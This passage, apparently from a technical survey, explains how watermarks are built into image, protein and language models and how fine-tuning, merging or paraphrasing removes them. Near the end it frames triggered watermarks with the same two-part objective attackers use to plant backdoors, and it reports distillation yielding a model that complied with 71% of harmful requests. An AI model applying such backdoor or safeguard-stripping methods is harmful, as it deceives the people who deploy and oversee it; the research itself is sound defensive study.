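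Users can also average the weights of two copies that carry different messages. When Feng and colleagues did this, the bits on which the messages agreed survived almost perfectly, and the rest became random. Two random 48-bit messages agree on about 24 bits, so an image from the merged model would match each message on about 35 bits, well short of the 41 needed for a false positive rate of one in a million. About one unmarked image in a thousand would match at least that many bits by chance. An owner who expects customers to collude therefore needs messages designed for tracing groups, a long-studied problem called traitor tracing.

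### Stable Signature and the choice of target

Stable Signature is a year older than AquaLoRA and leaves the denoising network alone. Fernandez and colleagues fine-tune only the decoder that turns latents into images, with a loss of the form

L = L_image(D_θ(z), D_0(z)) + λ · L_message(E(D_θ(z)), m)

D_0 and D_θ are the original and fine-tuned decoders, and E is an extractor trained beforehand and then frozen. The first term penalises visible differences between the two decoders' images of the same latent, and the second penalises errors in the bits E extracts. The two terms conflict, because a decoder that reproduced the original images exactly would leave no mark. In AquaLoRA, the target already contains the mark, so one model could in principle reduce the whole loss to zero.

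Because the latent stays the same, the picture's composition does too, which explains Stable Signature's DreamSim score of only 0.018. The mark is also robust to cropping. Fernandez and colleagues detected it in more than 90% of images cropped to 10% of their content, at a false positive rate below one in a million. It is much weaker against regeneration. When Feng and colleagues added noise to marked images and removed it with a clean diffusion model, Stable Signature's bit accuracy fell to 48.58%, while AquaLoRA's was 87.58%.

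Rebuffi and colleagues tested whether including the watermark in the training target helps. Their method, DistSeal, first trains a separate program to watermark latents, then trains a model to reproduce the marked results. They taught the decoder of an ImageNet diffusion model the same 64-bit watermark in two ways, once with marked images as the target and once with Stable Signature's loss, whose target is the unmarked image. "Combined edits" means JPEG compression, cropping and a brightness change applied together.

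| Target image | λ | FID | Average bit accuracy (%) | After combined edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (separate program) | – | 11.42 | 95.18 | 84.28 |
| Marked | 0 | 11.34 | 94.41 | 82.58 |
| Marked | 0.1 | 11.48 | 96.77 | 91.34 |
| Unmarked | 0.1 | 11.39 | 94.59 | 73.24 |
| Unmarked | 0.5 | 12.09 | 95.44 | 77.65 |
| Unmarked | 1.0 | 14.14 | 80.54 | 58.58 |

At λ = 0.1, the two versions have nearly the same FID, but the marked target gives much better accuracy after combined edits. Increasing λ does not close the gap. At λ = 1.0, the decoder still recovers every bit from unedited images, but it has apparently learned a pattern that edits easily destroy. This is good evidence that a marked target makes a watermark more robust at a given FID. It doesn't show which decoder stays closer to the original, because FID compares both decoders' images with photographs.

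### WaDiff: one model for many users

*A Watermark-Conditioned Diffusion Model for IP Protection* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents WaDiff, a method for a company that runs the model itself and wants to know which customer made an image. The network takes the customer's 48-bit message as an extra input, through added channels, so one set of weights serves every customer. Fine-tuning changes only the layer that processes the message and the first block of the denoising network.

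WaDiff's consistency loss is plain prediction matching:

L_keep = E‖ε_θ(z_t, m) − ε_0(z_t)‖²

Both models receive the same noisy latent, without an offset. A separate message loss penalises wrong bits in the image obtained by removing the predicted noise in a single step. It applies only in the less noisy half of the process, because a one-step estimate from a very noisy latent is too poor to read the message from. In the noisier half, all customers share a null message, and training uses only the consistency loss. Giving the message loss more weight made customers easier to identify but worsened FID.

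On Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID rose by 0.41, and Min and colleagues identified the right customer for 98.20% of images among 10,000 customers and 93.44% among a million. They also report a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.999, out of a maximum of 1, between images that carry different customers' messages. The choice of message therefore hardly affects the picture. However, this score doesn't compare marked images with unmarked ones, so it could still be 0.999 if fine-tuning had changed every customer's images in the same way.

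AquaLoRA's consistency loss compares the models on images that the original model generated, but Min and colleagues used 5,000 captioned photographs for WaDiff's. A low loss for WaDiff is therefore weaker evidence about the images that users will generate. WaDiff is also a poor fit for released weights, because anyone running the model could supply the null message at every step.

### FoldMark: the same losses for proteins

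*FoldMark* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar design to models that generate or predict three-dimensional protein structures. A pretrained encoder hides a message by slightly shifting a structure's coordinates, and a trained decoder reads it. A protein stays the same when rotated, so the encoder's shifts rotate with the structure. A fixed offset to the coordinates, like the one AquaLoRA adds to the latent, would not rotate with it.

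Fine-tuning then combines a consistency loss, which compares the new model's prediction with the original's, and a message loss, which penalises wrong bits. The message scales the rows of the LoRA's correction, whereas in AquaLoRA it scales the ranks. The published formula has a sign error. It multiplies the message loss by (t − T)/T, which is never positive, so minimising the product would reward wrong bits. Zhang and colleagues say the message should count more as t approaches 0, which suggests they meant (T − t)/T.

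They measured damage to generated structures with scRMSD. This test designs an amino-acid sequence for a structure, predicts how that sequence would fold and measures the gap between the two structures in ångströms. For FoldFlow, one of three structure generators they tested, the results with a 16-bit message were:

| Method | Bit accuracy (%) | scRMSD |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 1.926 |
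| FoldMark | 98.9 | 2.114 |
| WaDiff | 80.1 | 2.397 |
| AquaLoRA | 71.7 | 2.446 |

FoldMark did best on both measures, but Zhang and colleagues themselves adapted the other two methods from images, which may partly explain those methods' low scores. They describe FoldMark's effect on structures as minimal, but scRMSD increased by about 10%, and protein designers often count a design as successful only if its scRMSD is below 2 ångströms. With 32 bits, scRMSD rose to 2.307 ångströms.

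The loss of quality from watermarking is easier to interpret for ESMFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. An image model can often replace one good picture with another, but structure prediction has a right answer, so any added error makes the model worse. A 16-bit message raised the average error from 2.241 to 2.571 ångströms, and the decoder recovered only 86.9% of the bits.

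*MARCO* (2026) introduced a protein watermark that leaves the pre-trained weights unmodified. The paper reports "negligible geometric deviation". Keeping the weights fixed rules out lasting damage to the model, but the outputs must still change enough for a detector to recognise them.

### Watermarks that adapt to the image

DistSeal can also put its watermark into the denoising network, as AquaLoRA does. The main difference is that its offset depends on the latent as well as the message:

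z_w = z_0 + s · W(z_0, m)

where W is the watermarking network and s sets the strength. This lets the network hide the mark where a particular image can best conceal it. When Rebuffi and colleagues removed the dependence on the image, average bit accuracy fell from 95.18% to 91.81%, and accuracy after combined edits fell from 84.28% to 73.94%. FID barely changed, from 11.42 to 11.29. They made this comparison with the separate watermarking program, before teaching the mark to a generator.

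An adaptive offset should also make averaging less useful to an attacker, since averaging reveals only the part of the mark that images share. But the change of variables behind AquaLoRA's loss no longer works. Two clean latents with different noise can produce the same z_t, and each now has its own offset, so z_t no longer determines z′_t. The original model's prediction at z_t is therefore no longer the ideal target for the marked distribution.

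Rebuffi and colleagues avoided the problem by using the ordinary diffusion loss. They resumed the model's original training for 100,000 steps, adding one fixed message to the latents of the training images. The new model reached an average bit accuracy of 94.78%, close to the separate program's 95.18%. Its FID was 10.90, compared with 10.66 for the unmarked model.

In AquaLoRA's ablation, by contrast, the ordinary loss taught the model nothing useful. But Rebuffi and colleagues trained for longer, on the model's own training data, and with one message instead of a new random one at each step. The ablation is therefore evidence that matching works much better in a short run with many messages, but not that ordinary training can't teach a watermark. AquaLoRA's approach is more practical for most people who fine-tune a public model, because they don't have its training data.

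The FID of 10.90 is encouraging but doesn't isolate the watermark's effect. Another 100,000 training steps could change FID even without a watermark, and the main comparison doesn't include a model given the same extra training on unmarked latents.

DistSeal also shows that the mark can form late in denoising. Rebuffi and colleagues used the original model for most of the steps and switched to the marked model for the last few. Bit accuracy remained high, and with five marked steps the images looked very similar to the original model's. A watermark in the denoising network therefore doesn't have to change a picture's composition, which largely takes shape earlier. This fits the evidence that much of the visible change AquaLoRA causes is avoidable.

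A watermark in the decoder survives later fine-tuning of the denoising network, as Meta points out about Stable Signature, but a user can remove it by swapping in a clean decoder. Fine-tuning can erase a watermark in the denoising network itself. Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned their marked diffusion model on 50 unmarked images of a single class, and bit accuracy fell to about 82% at a low learning rate and 70% at a higher one. Keeping the false positive rate below one in a million requires 51 of the 64 bits to be correct, or about 80%, so the average image would pass narrowly at the low learning rate and fail at the higher one.

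### Watermarks for shared LoRAs

Many creators now share a small LoRA for a style or character instead of a whole model. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) trains a watermark together with each style. The paper acknowledges that this method leaves more visible traces than post-hoc methods and needs larger files than usual.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Key*, instead train one watermark LoRA that a creator can add to any number of others. In their tests, protecting ten LoRAs took 5.1 hours, compared with 153.7 hours for AuthenLoRA. Their watermark loss is the same as AquaLoRA's: the new model's prediction on the shifted latent should match the original's on the unshifted one. They add a measure of whether the picture's content has changed, based on features from an image-recognition network, and use its gradient to correct each update:

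g = g_mark − (⟨g_mark, g_content⟩ / ‖g_content‖²) · g_content

For example, if g_mark is (3, 4) and g_content is (1, 0), the update becomes (0, 4). To first order, this update does not change the content measure. The formula removes the shared component even when the two gradients agree, so training loses some updates that would have helped both goals. Correcting only conflicting gradients would avoid this.

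With LoRAs for particular subjects on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wang and colleagues report these averages:

| Method | FID | DreamSim | Bit accuracy (%) | After distortions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 17.53 | – | – | – |
| DwtDct (post-hoc) | 18.26 | 0.18 | 90.48 | 47.13 |
| Stable Signature | 21.69 | 0.21 | 98.30 | 86.23 |
| AquaLoRA | 20.22 | 0.26 | 86.38 | 85.38 |
| AuthenLoRA | 19.85 | 0.24 | 94.27 | 92.15 |
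| LoRA-Key | 18.72 | 0.20 | 98.23 | 97.85 |

LoRA-Key clearly improves on AquaLoRA in this setting, but the DreamSim scores here are not comparable with those of Feng and colleagues. Stable Signature scored 0.018 in the earlier tests and 0.21 here, and DwtDct's 0.18 is surprisingly high for a method that makes faint changes to a finished image. Wang and colleagues may have compared marked images with something other than the matching unmarked image. If so, part of every score in the column is unrelated to the watermark, and LoRA-Key's 0.20 doesn't mean that it changes images as much as AquaLoRA did in its own paper.

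The method also works on newer and larger models. On Stable Diffusion XL, bit accuracy was 96.27%, or 91.88% after distortions, and on PixArt-α, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, it was 99.24%. Wang and colleagues give FID scores of 17.72 and 19.49 for the watermarked models but none for the unmarked versions, so the results are evidence that the watermark can be detected but don't show whether fine-tuning preserved the distribution of images.

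### A decoder that requires the watermark

Lei, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios*, use preservation to stop users from avoiding a watermark. Their method, DistriMark, puts the message into the starting noise. A user could normally replace that noise, so DistriMark connects it to the image decoder and fine-tunes the decoder. This trains the decoder to match the original decoder's image when the noise carries a watermark and to produce random noise when it doesn't.

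On Stable Diffusion 2, Lei and colleagues recovered 98.3% of the bits from unedited images and 93.9% after distortions, compared with 98.9% and 81.2% for Stable Signature. FID was 14.6, slightly worse than Stable Signature's 13.4. The protection still depends on users keeping the altered decoder, because someone with a clean decoder for the same latents could use it with ordinary starting noise and get unmarked images.

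## Watermarks in the weights of language models

Users of a public model control its decoding, so a text watermark has to be in the weights. Gu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can learn such a watermark by imitation, a method they call watermark distillation. A frozen teacher applies a watermark during decoding, and a student that starts as a copy of the teacher trains to produce similar text without the watermarking program.

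### Imitating a watermarked decoder

Gu and colleagues tested two losses, one a form of prediction matching and the other a form of sample replay. Let p_w be the original model's next-token distribution after the watermarking program has changed it. The logit-based loss compares whole distributions at every position in ordinary text from a dataset D:

L_logit = E_{x∼D} Σ_i KL(p_w(· | x_<i) ‖ p_θ(· | x_<i))

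The sampling-based loss is the ordinary next-token loss on text that the marked decoder wrote:

L_sampling = −E_{x∼p_w} Σ_i log p_θ(x_i | x_<i)

The logit-based loss requires the teacher and student to have the same vocabulary. The sampling-based loss doesn't, but Gu and colleagues had to generate 640,000 watermarked texts before they could use it.

Both losses include the watermark in the training target, as AquaLoRA does with its offset, so even a student that matched the target perfectly would have all of the marked decoder's drift.

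How well a student learned depended mostly on how many preceding tokens the watermarking rule used. The table gives median p-values for 200-token texts from Llama 2 7B. A p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, so the median for unmarked text is 0.5. The token-set watermark in the table adds 2 to the model's scores for a quarter of the vocabulary.

| Watermark | Preceding tokens used | Marked decoder | Logit-based student | Sampling-based student |
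|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token set | 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Token set | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Token set | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Aaronson's rule | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Aaronson's rule | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Aaronson's rule | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If a token-set rule ignores the preceding text, the model has only one set to learn. If the rule depends on one preceding token, Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000 sets, and with two preceding tokens there are about a billion. The sets look random, so learning some of them doesn't help with the rest. Logit-based training covered only about 164 million positions. Training five times longer on more data lowered the median p-value for the two-token rule from 0.1 to 0.012, so the harder rules seem learnable with more data.

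The watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which reads random numbers from a long list, was hard for the logit-based student to learn for a different reason. With 256 possible starting places in the list, that student's text had a median p-value of 0.08, while the sampling-based student's had 0.0001, the lowest the test could give. Ordinary text doesn't reveal the starting place, so the logit-based student can do no better than average over all of them. That average is close to the original distribution, because the watermark is distortion-free over random keys. Consistent with this, the student's perplexity was 16.5 with a single starting place and 11.3 with 256, compared with 11.8 for the unmarked model.

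For the token-set rule with one preceding token, perplexity was 16.5 for the marked decoder, 17.6 for the logit-based student and 19.2 for the sampling-based student. Most of the students' increase over the baseline of 11.8 therefore came from the watermark, and the rest came from imperfect imitation.

The sampling-based loss also lets an adversary copy someone else's watermark, since training with it requires only watermarked text. Gu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, on the outputs of a watermarked chat model that refused every harmful request in their test. The trained Alpaca complied with 71% of those requests, and its harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 under the chat model's detector. A positive test is therefore weak evidence about which model wrote a text if an adversary could have collected watermarked outputs.

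### GaussMark: random noise as the key

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) watermarks a model without further training. The method adds Gaussian noise ξ with standard deviation σ to one weight matrix in one layer, and this noise is the key. Users then generate text in the ordinary way.

The detector uses the original model to compute g(y), the gradient of log p_0(y) with respect to the chosen weights. This gradient is the direction in which a small weight change raises the probability of text y fastest. The test statistic measures how well it lines up with the key:

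ψ(y) = ⟨ξ, g(y)⟩ / (σ · ‖g(y)‖)

For small noise, ⟨ξ, g(y)⟩ is approximately log p_θ(y) − log p_0(y), where p_θ is the marked model. The marked model tends to produce texts that the noise made more likely, so its texts tend to have high scores.

If the author of a text had no access to the key or the marked model, ξ is independent of g(y). The product ⟨ξ, g(y)⟩ is then normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖g(y)‖, so ψ is standard normal. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%, whether a person or another model wrote the text.

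This probability is over the random choice of key, but an owner uses one key many times. If many texts have similar gradients, a key could by chance flag many of them. Zhao and colleagues tested ten wrong keys on text from one marked model, and each key flagged between 0.8% and 1.4% of the text. This is reassuring, at least for the kind of text they tested.

#### How far the noise moves the model

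Zhao and colleagues prove that, on average over keys,

E_ξ KL(p_θ ‖ p_0) ≤ C · σ² · d

where d is the number of weights that receive noise. The proof treats the KL divergence as a function of the weight change. This function is zero when nothing changes and can't be negative, so its slope there is also zero. If its curvature never exceeds M, the divergence is at most (M/2) · ‖ξ‖². The average of ‖ξ‖² is σ²d, so C = M/2.

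Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the bound. For very small noise, the average divergence is approximately σ²/2 times the sum of the weights' Fisher information, the same quantity that elastic weight consolidation uses. But C must cover the worst curvature anywhere, and Zhao and colleagues note that it could in principle grow exponentially with the network's depth. The noise also isn't always small; in their tests on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, it was about as large as the weights of the chosen matrix. The bound shows how drift depends on the amount of noise, but it is unlikely to give a useful figure for a real model.

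Block and colleagues illustrate the test with a toy model whose output is d independent Gaussian numbers, with the weights as their means. For small σ, marked outputs score about σ√d on average, and the KL divergence is about σ²d/2, so the average score is about √(2 · KL). Detecting 99% of marked outputs at a false positive rate of one in a million requires an average score of about 7.1, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 25 nats. This is well above 13.6 nats, the minimum for any detector with those error rates.

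### MarkTune: the detector as a reward

The owner of a GaussMark model can strengthen the watermark by adding more noise, but random noise also changes the text in ways that don't help detection. MarkTune, the method of Zhao and colleagues, starts with weaker noise and then trains the model to write text that scores higher. It maximises

J(θ) = E_{y∼p_θ}[ψ(y)] − λ · L_keep(θ)

The detector keeps using the original model and the same key, so training doesn't affect the false positive guarantee.

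The first term averages over text from the model being trained, because the detector must recognise what the new model writes. Zhao and colleagues optimise it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. For each prompt, the current model writes eight responses and the training program computes ψ for each. It then raises the probability of responses that score above the group's average, lowers that of the others, and limits how much any response can influence one update. Training Qwen3-4B-Base this way took 200 steps, or about eight hours on four H200 chips.

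L_keep is usually the ordinary next-token loss on human-written web text. The alternative is KL(p_θ ‖ p_big), where p_big is a larger model from the same family. Without L_keep, the model reached a TPR of 0.992 at an FPR of 1%, but its perplexity rose from 4.92 to 5.88. Starting without the initial noise gave a TPR of 0.952, a perplexity of 6.21 and much more repetition.

For 200-token continuations of news articles, the complete method gave these results:

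| Qwen3-4B-Base | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.01% FPR | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.010 | – | 4.92 | 0.98 |
| Distilled token-set watermark | 0.762 | 0.302 | 5.54 | 0.98 |
| GaussMark | 0.788 | 0.484 | 5.16 | 0.98 |
| MarkTune | 0.964 | 0.800 | 5.04 | 0.97 |

The larger Qwen3-8B scored the texts for perplexity. MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with human ones, and a higher score is better. Detection improved much more than text quality did. On Llama 2 7B, the TPR rose from 0.712 to 0.982, while perplexity fell only from 6.78 to 6.75. When the same model answered questions, MarkTune's perplexity was slightly worse than GaussMark's, at 8.19 against 8.13. The watermark is harder to detect in short texts. For Qwen, the TPR was only 0.414 at 50 tokens.

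Zhao and colleagues also tested general knowledge, mathematics and programming. GaussMark, MarkTune and the distilled watermark barely affected general knowledge. In mathematics and programming, MarkTune ranked first or second of the three and did considerably better than GaussMark, especially in programming. This suggests that the model kept its abilities, but accuracy can stay the same even if the model words its answers differently or gets different questions wrong.

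### The dispute over the anchor

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a KL penalty towards the original model. Zhao and colleagues reject this penalty because it opposes the watermark reward. They add that the original model is imperfect, so good text need not resemble its output. Block and colleagues had already argued that total variation (TV) distance is too strict a standard, since people notice only some of the differences it measures. They suggest comparing texts by the features people use to judge quality.

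Zhao and colleagues tested the choice of anchor by replacing human text with a KL penalty towards the original model. They report two checkpoints from this training, one close to MarkTune in text quality and the other close to it in detection. The table also includes their results with the larger model as the anchor.

| Anchor | λ | TPR at 1% FPR | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GaussMark) | – | 0.788 | 5.16 | 0.98 |
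| Original model, similar quality | 0.01 | 0.796 | 5.09 | 0.98 |
| Original model, similar detection | 0.01 | 0.940 | 5.46 | 0.94 |
| Larger model | 0.01 | 0.854 | 5.13 | 0.97 |
| Larger model | 0.005 | 0.930 | 5.36 | 0.95 |
| Human text | 0.01 | 0.964 | 5.04 | 0.97 |

Human text clearly gives the best combination of detection and text quality. But the original model and the larger model give similar trade-offs, which weakens the argument that closeness to the original is the problem. The advantage may come mostly from human text, or from using the next-token loss instead of a KL penalty on the model's own samples. Zhao and colleagues report only one value of λ for the original model, so a better setting may exist.

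Their theory gives another reason why anchoring to the original brought little improvement over GaussMark. Suppose the reward is simply r(y) = ⟨ξ, g(y)⟩ and the penalty is λ · KL(p ‖ q) for some anchor q. The best distribution is then

p(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

If q is the original model, no other distribution with the same average reward as the solution has a smaller reverse KL from the original. Zhao and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which log-probabilities are linear in the weights, apart from a normalising term. There, the solution is GaussMark with its noise multiplied by 1/λ, so GaussMark already has the best possible trade-off between reward and drift, and training towards the original can't improve it. Real networks aren't linear, so training might still improve the trade-off for them.

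#### The case for the original model

An owner may have good reason to want unchanged behaviour, such as having tested the original model for safety or having customers whose software depends on how it answers. For such an owner, the conflict between the reward and the penalty is a real drawback, and replacing the anchor only removes it from the training loss.

The detection rates imply a substantial divergence from the original model. At an FPR of 0.01%, GaussMark's TPR of 0.484 requires a KL divergence from the original of at least 3.8 nats per text, and MarkTune's 0.800 requires at least 6.9. MarkTune has better perplexity than GaussMark even though its minimum divergence is nearly twice as large. These are only lower bounds, and GaussMark's actual divergence may be larger than MarkTune's, because its noise also causes changes that the detector doesn't measure. Zhao and colleagues don't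 report this divergence for any of the trained models, and they acknowledge that their quality measures are distinct from it.

In the same tests, text generated with Aaronson's decoding rule had a perplexity of 4.89, slightly better than the unmarked model's 4.92, even though 18% of its three-token sequences were repeats, compared with 4% for the unmarked model.

Human text may also be a less suitable anchor for other models. Zhao and colleagues tested base models, which mostly continue text. Fine-tuning the unmarked Qwen model on web text alone barely changed its perplexity, which was 4.97 afterward, so the web text was probably close to what the model already wrote. A chat model's answers are much less like web pages, and the same anchor might pull it away from its instruction training.

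Human text therefore seems a good choice for an owner who mainly wants fluent, detectable text. An owner who wants to preserve behaviour should anchor to the original model and accept a weaker mark, unless the mark can be limited to certain topics. Either owner can measure the KL divergence afterwards by scoring the new model's text with both models.

### Learning the rule and the model together

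In ordinary distillation, the detector tests for a fixed rule that the student has only partly learned. OpenMark, a method in Xue and colleagues' OpenMarkX platform, adapts the rule to what the student can learn. A small network reads an embedding of the preceding ten words and assigns every possible next token a number between −1 and 1. Adding a multiple of these numbers to the frozen original model's scores produces the target distribution. Training teaches the student to match this target and adjusts the small network to make the target easier to match.

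Without further constraints, the small network could reduce the loss to zero by assigning 0 to every token, which would leave no watermark. Extra penalties therefore keep its numbers away from zero, balance them across the vocabulary and discourage it from always favouring the same tokens. To test a text, the detector averages the numbers for the tokens in it.

On LLaMA3-8B, OpenMark reached a TPR of 0.92 at an FPR of 1%, compared with 0.83 for a distilled token-set watermark. Its perplexity was 4.2, against 4.9 for the distilled watermark and 3.6 for the unmarked model. When Xue and colleagues used a fixed neural rule instead of a learned one, the TPR fell to 0.86 and perplexity rose to 4.6. Accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell by at most 0.43 percentage points, but OpenMark's 17% increase in perplexity over the unmarked model suggests that it changes the output distribution.

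### OpenStamp: a watermark in the last layer

*OpenStamp* (August 2026) presents a watermark that needs no fine-tuning of the language model. The owner adds a fixed matrix to the unembedding layer:

ΔW = G · S · P

P maps the model's internal state to a space where passages with similar meanings lie close together. S uses the result to choose a mixture of fixed token sets, and G raises the scores of the tokens in those sets. A paraphrase tends to produce a similar mixture, so it can keep some of the watermark.

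The detector compares how likely the marked and original models find each token:

score(x) = (1/n) · Σ_i log(p_θ(x_i | x_<i) / p_0(x_i | x_<i))

where n is the number of tokens. Averaged over texts of length n from the marked model, this score is exactly KL(p_θ ‖ p_0)/n, the drift per token. The owner can't raise the average score without increasing the drift by the same amount.

*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) gives a limit on this test's false positive rate. Over the original model's texts, the ratio p_θ(x)/p_0(x) averages 1, so it can be 100 or more at most 1% of the time. A threshold of log 100, or 4.6 nats, on the total score therefore keeps the false positive rate on those texts at or below 1%. The limit doesn't cover text from people or other models, so the owner has to set a threshold for such text by testing. GaussMark's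 guarantee does cover it.

In its own tests on Llama 2 7B, OpenStamp detected at least 99.9% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, with a perplexity of about 13.3. The bias-based watermark of Christ and colleagues detected about 87% at a similar perplexity. The OpenStamp model's accuracy on three benchmarks was statistically indistinguishable from the unmarked model's.

As with the bias-based watermark, the owner has to keep the original weights private, since subtracting them from the marked weights reveals ΔW. This rules out the method for models that are already public, including the Llama and Mistral models in the tests. A user without the original weights could replace the last layer and train a new one, but this takes a lot of compute. After 800 million tokens of training, perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model.

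### Survival under further training

Fine-tuning on ordinary text can erase a learned watermark, because the text doesn't contain the mark and training corrects it as if it were an error. Users often fine-tune public models without knowing that they are watermarked. When Zhao and colleagues trained a strongly marked GaussMark model on web text for 1,000 steps, the watermark's true positive rate fell from 0.970 to 0.726, while perplexity improved from 5.79 to 5.37. Xue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on marked text, by contrast, preserved a distilled watermark.

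OpenMark includes a defence against this. Let L_anti measure how far the model is from a target with the opposite token preferences. Training adds the penalty

β · [L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ − α · ∇L_anti/‖∇L_anti‖)]

The term in brackets is how much closer a weight change of length α, in the most damaging direction, would bring the model to that opposite target. Keeping this term small makes the watermark less sensitive to such changes.

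The defence helps but doesn't make the watermark permanent. At an FPR of 5%, OpenMark's TPR fell from 0.99 to 0.70 after 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics and to 0.37 after 1,500. The best of the other methods in that comparison had TPRs of 0.48 and 0.23 at the same points. The next table uses an FPR of 1% (at most 1% for OpenStamp).

| Watermark | Model | Further training | TPR before | TPR after |
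|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarkTune | Qwen3-4B-Base | 1,500 steps, web text | 0.964 | 0.730 |
| OpenMark | LLaMA3-8B | 300 steps, mathematics | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| OpenMark | LLaMA3-8B | 1,500 steps, mathematics | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| OpenStamp | Llama 2 7B | 500 steps, web text | 0.948 | 0.288 |
| OpenStamp | Mistral 7B | 500 steps, web text | 0.854 | 0.116 |

These results aren't comparable across methods, because the models, training data and text lengths all differ. The OpenStamp figures come from Shekhar and colleagues, who used texts of only 64 tokens and the fixed threshold of 4.6 nats. Most marked texts from the fine-tuned models still scored higher than unmarked ones, so a lower threshold or longer texts would recover some of the lost detections. In the OpenStamp paper's tests, which used 200-token texts, OpenStamp survived fine-tuning on web text better than GaussMark, distillation and the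 bias-based watermark.

Still, Shekhar and colleagues' result is worrying for owners, because fine-tuning the earlier layers on only about two million tokens weakened the signal without changing the marked last layer. Shekhar and colleagues show that the average score per token changes by approximately Cov(d, r), where d is the watermark's addition to each token's score, r is the modification's addition, and the covariance is over tokens from the marked model. For Llama, the predicted fall was 0.216 nats per token and the measured fall was 0.211.

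The direction of a change therefore matters as well as its size. When Shekhar and colleagues removed the 30% of weights closest to zero in each layer, the largest shifts in token scores were about three-quarters as big as those from fine-tuning. Yet the TPR on Llama fell only to 0.908, presumably because pruning does not tend to counteract the watermark.

Other changes to the weights affect the methods differently. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers lowered MarkTune's TPR from 0.964 to 0.754 but had almost no effect on OpenStamp. Blending the marked weights equally with another model's lowered MarkTune's TPR to 0.584. In a similar test that blended an OpenMark model with its unmarked original, the TPR fell to 0.28.

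Users can rewrite the text instead of changing the model. MarkTune's TPR was 0.852 after light automatic paraphrasing and 0.254 after heavy paraphrasing. OpenStamp retained 0.907 on Llama after another model paraphrased the text, compared with 0.550 for GaussMark.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a watermark much more in some kinds of text than in others. The OpenStamp paper reports detection rates after fine-tuning the marked Llama model on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. At an FPR of 1%, OpenStamp still detected every marked continuation of a news article, but its TPR for answers to instructions was 0.699. GaussMark's TPR was 0.775 for news and 0.301 for answers, and a distilled watermark's was 0.952 and 0.090. An owner who checks only news articles could therefore conclude that the watermark has survived when it is mostly gone from the answers that users of an instruction-tuned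 model see.

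## Triggered watermarks and backdoors in image models

Watermarks that appear in every output change ordinary outputs by design, and later fine-tuning on ordinary data tends to erase them. An owner who only wants to recognise copies of a model can instead plant a triggered watermark, with the same two-part objective that attackers use for backdoors.

### One objective for owners and attackers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, write an attacker's goal as two conditions on the output distribution. In the notation used here, they are

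with the trigger: p_θ(x | c⁺) ≈ q(x)

without the trigger: p_θ(x | c) ≈ p_0(x | c)

where c is an ordinary prompt, c⁺ is the same prompt with the trigger added, p_0 is the original model and q is the distribution the attacker wants, such as pictures of a different object. If q is instead the original model's images with a hidden message added, the same two conditions describe an owner's watermark.

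Each condition becomes a training loss. L_add applies to prompts with the trigger, and L_keep applies to prompts without it, usually through prediction matching. Because the two losses apply to different prompts, a flexible enough model could bring both to zero.

### SleeperMark's three-term loss

*SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this objective to hide a 48-bit message in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The trigger is a rare five-character string at the start of the prompt. The message appears only in images generated with the trigger, so the owner can identify a copied model but can't trace the images its users publish.

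As in AquaLoRA, a small encoder turns the message into a fixed latent offset δ, and a decoder recovers the message. Wang and colleagues then fine-tune the U-Net on images that the original model generated from 10,000 prompts. To read the message in a finished image, the owner converts the image to a latent with Stable Diffusion's original image encoder, then applies the decoder.

The loss compares estimates of the clean latent. Given a noisy latent z_t and a noise prediction ε, the estimate is

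ẑ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t

For each noisy latent, the training program computes four estimates, using the new model and the frozen original, each with and without the trigger. It then minimises

L = η · w_1(t) · ‖ẑ_θ(c⁺) − (ẑ_orig(c⁺) + δ)‖² + w_2(t) · ‖ẑ_θ(c⁺) − ẑ_orig(c⁺)‖² + ‖ẑ_θ(c) − ẑ_orig(c)‖²

The first term shifts the triggered estimate by δ, and the second holds it at the original model's estimate. The third is prediction matching on ordinary prompts. Two time weights set the balance between the first two terms:

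w_1(t) = 1 / (1 + e^((t − 250)/100)), w_2(t) = 1 − w_1(t)

w_t is 0.92 at t = 1, the end of generation, 0.5 at t = 250 and 0.08 at t = 500. The watermark therefore enters mostly in the last quarter of the 1,000 steps, after the picture's composition has taken shape. Wang and colleagues chose late steps because, as in WaDiff, one-step estimates are more accurate there.

The constant η is 0.02, which makes the first term surprisingly weak. For a given z_t, the first two terms together are lowest when the shift in the triggered estimate is

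η · w_1 / (η · w_1 + w_2) · δ

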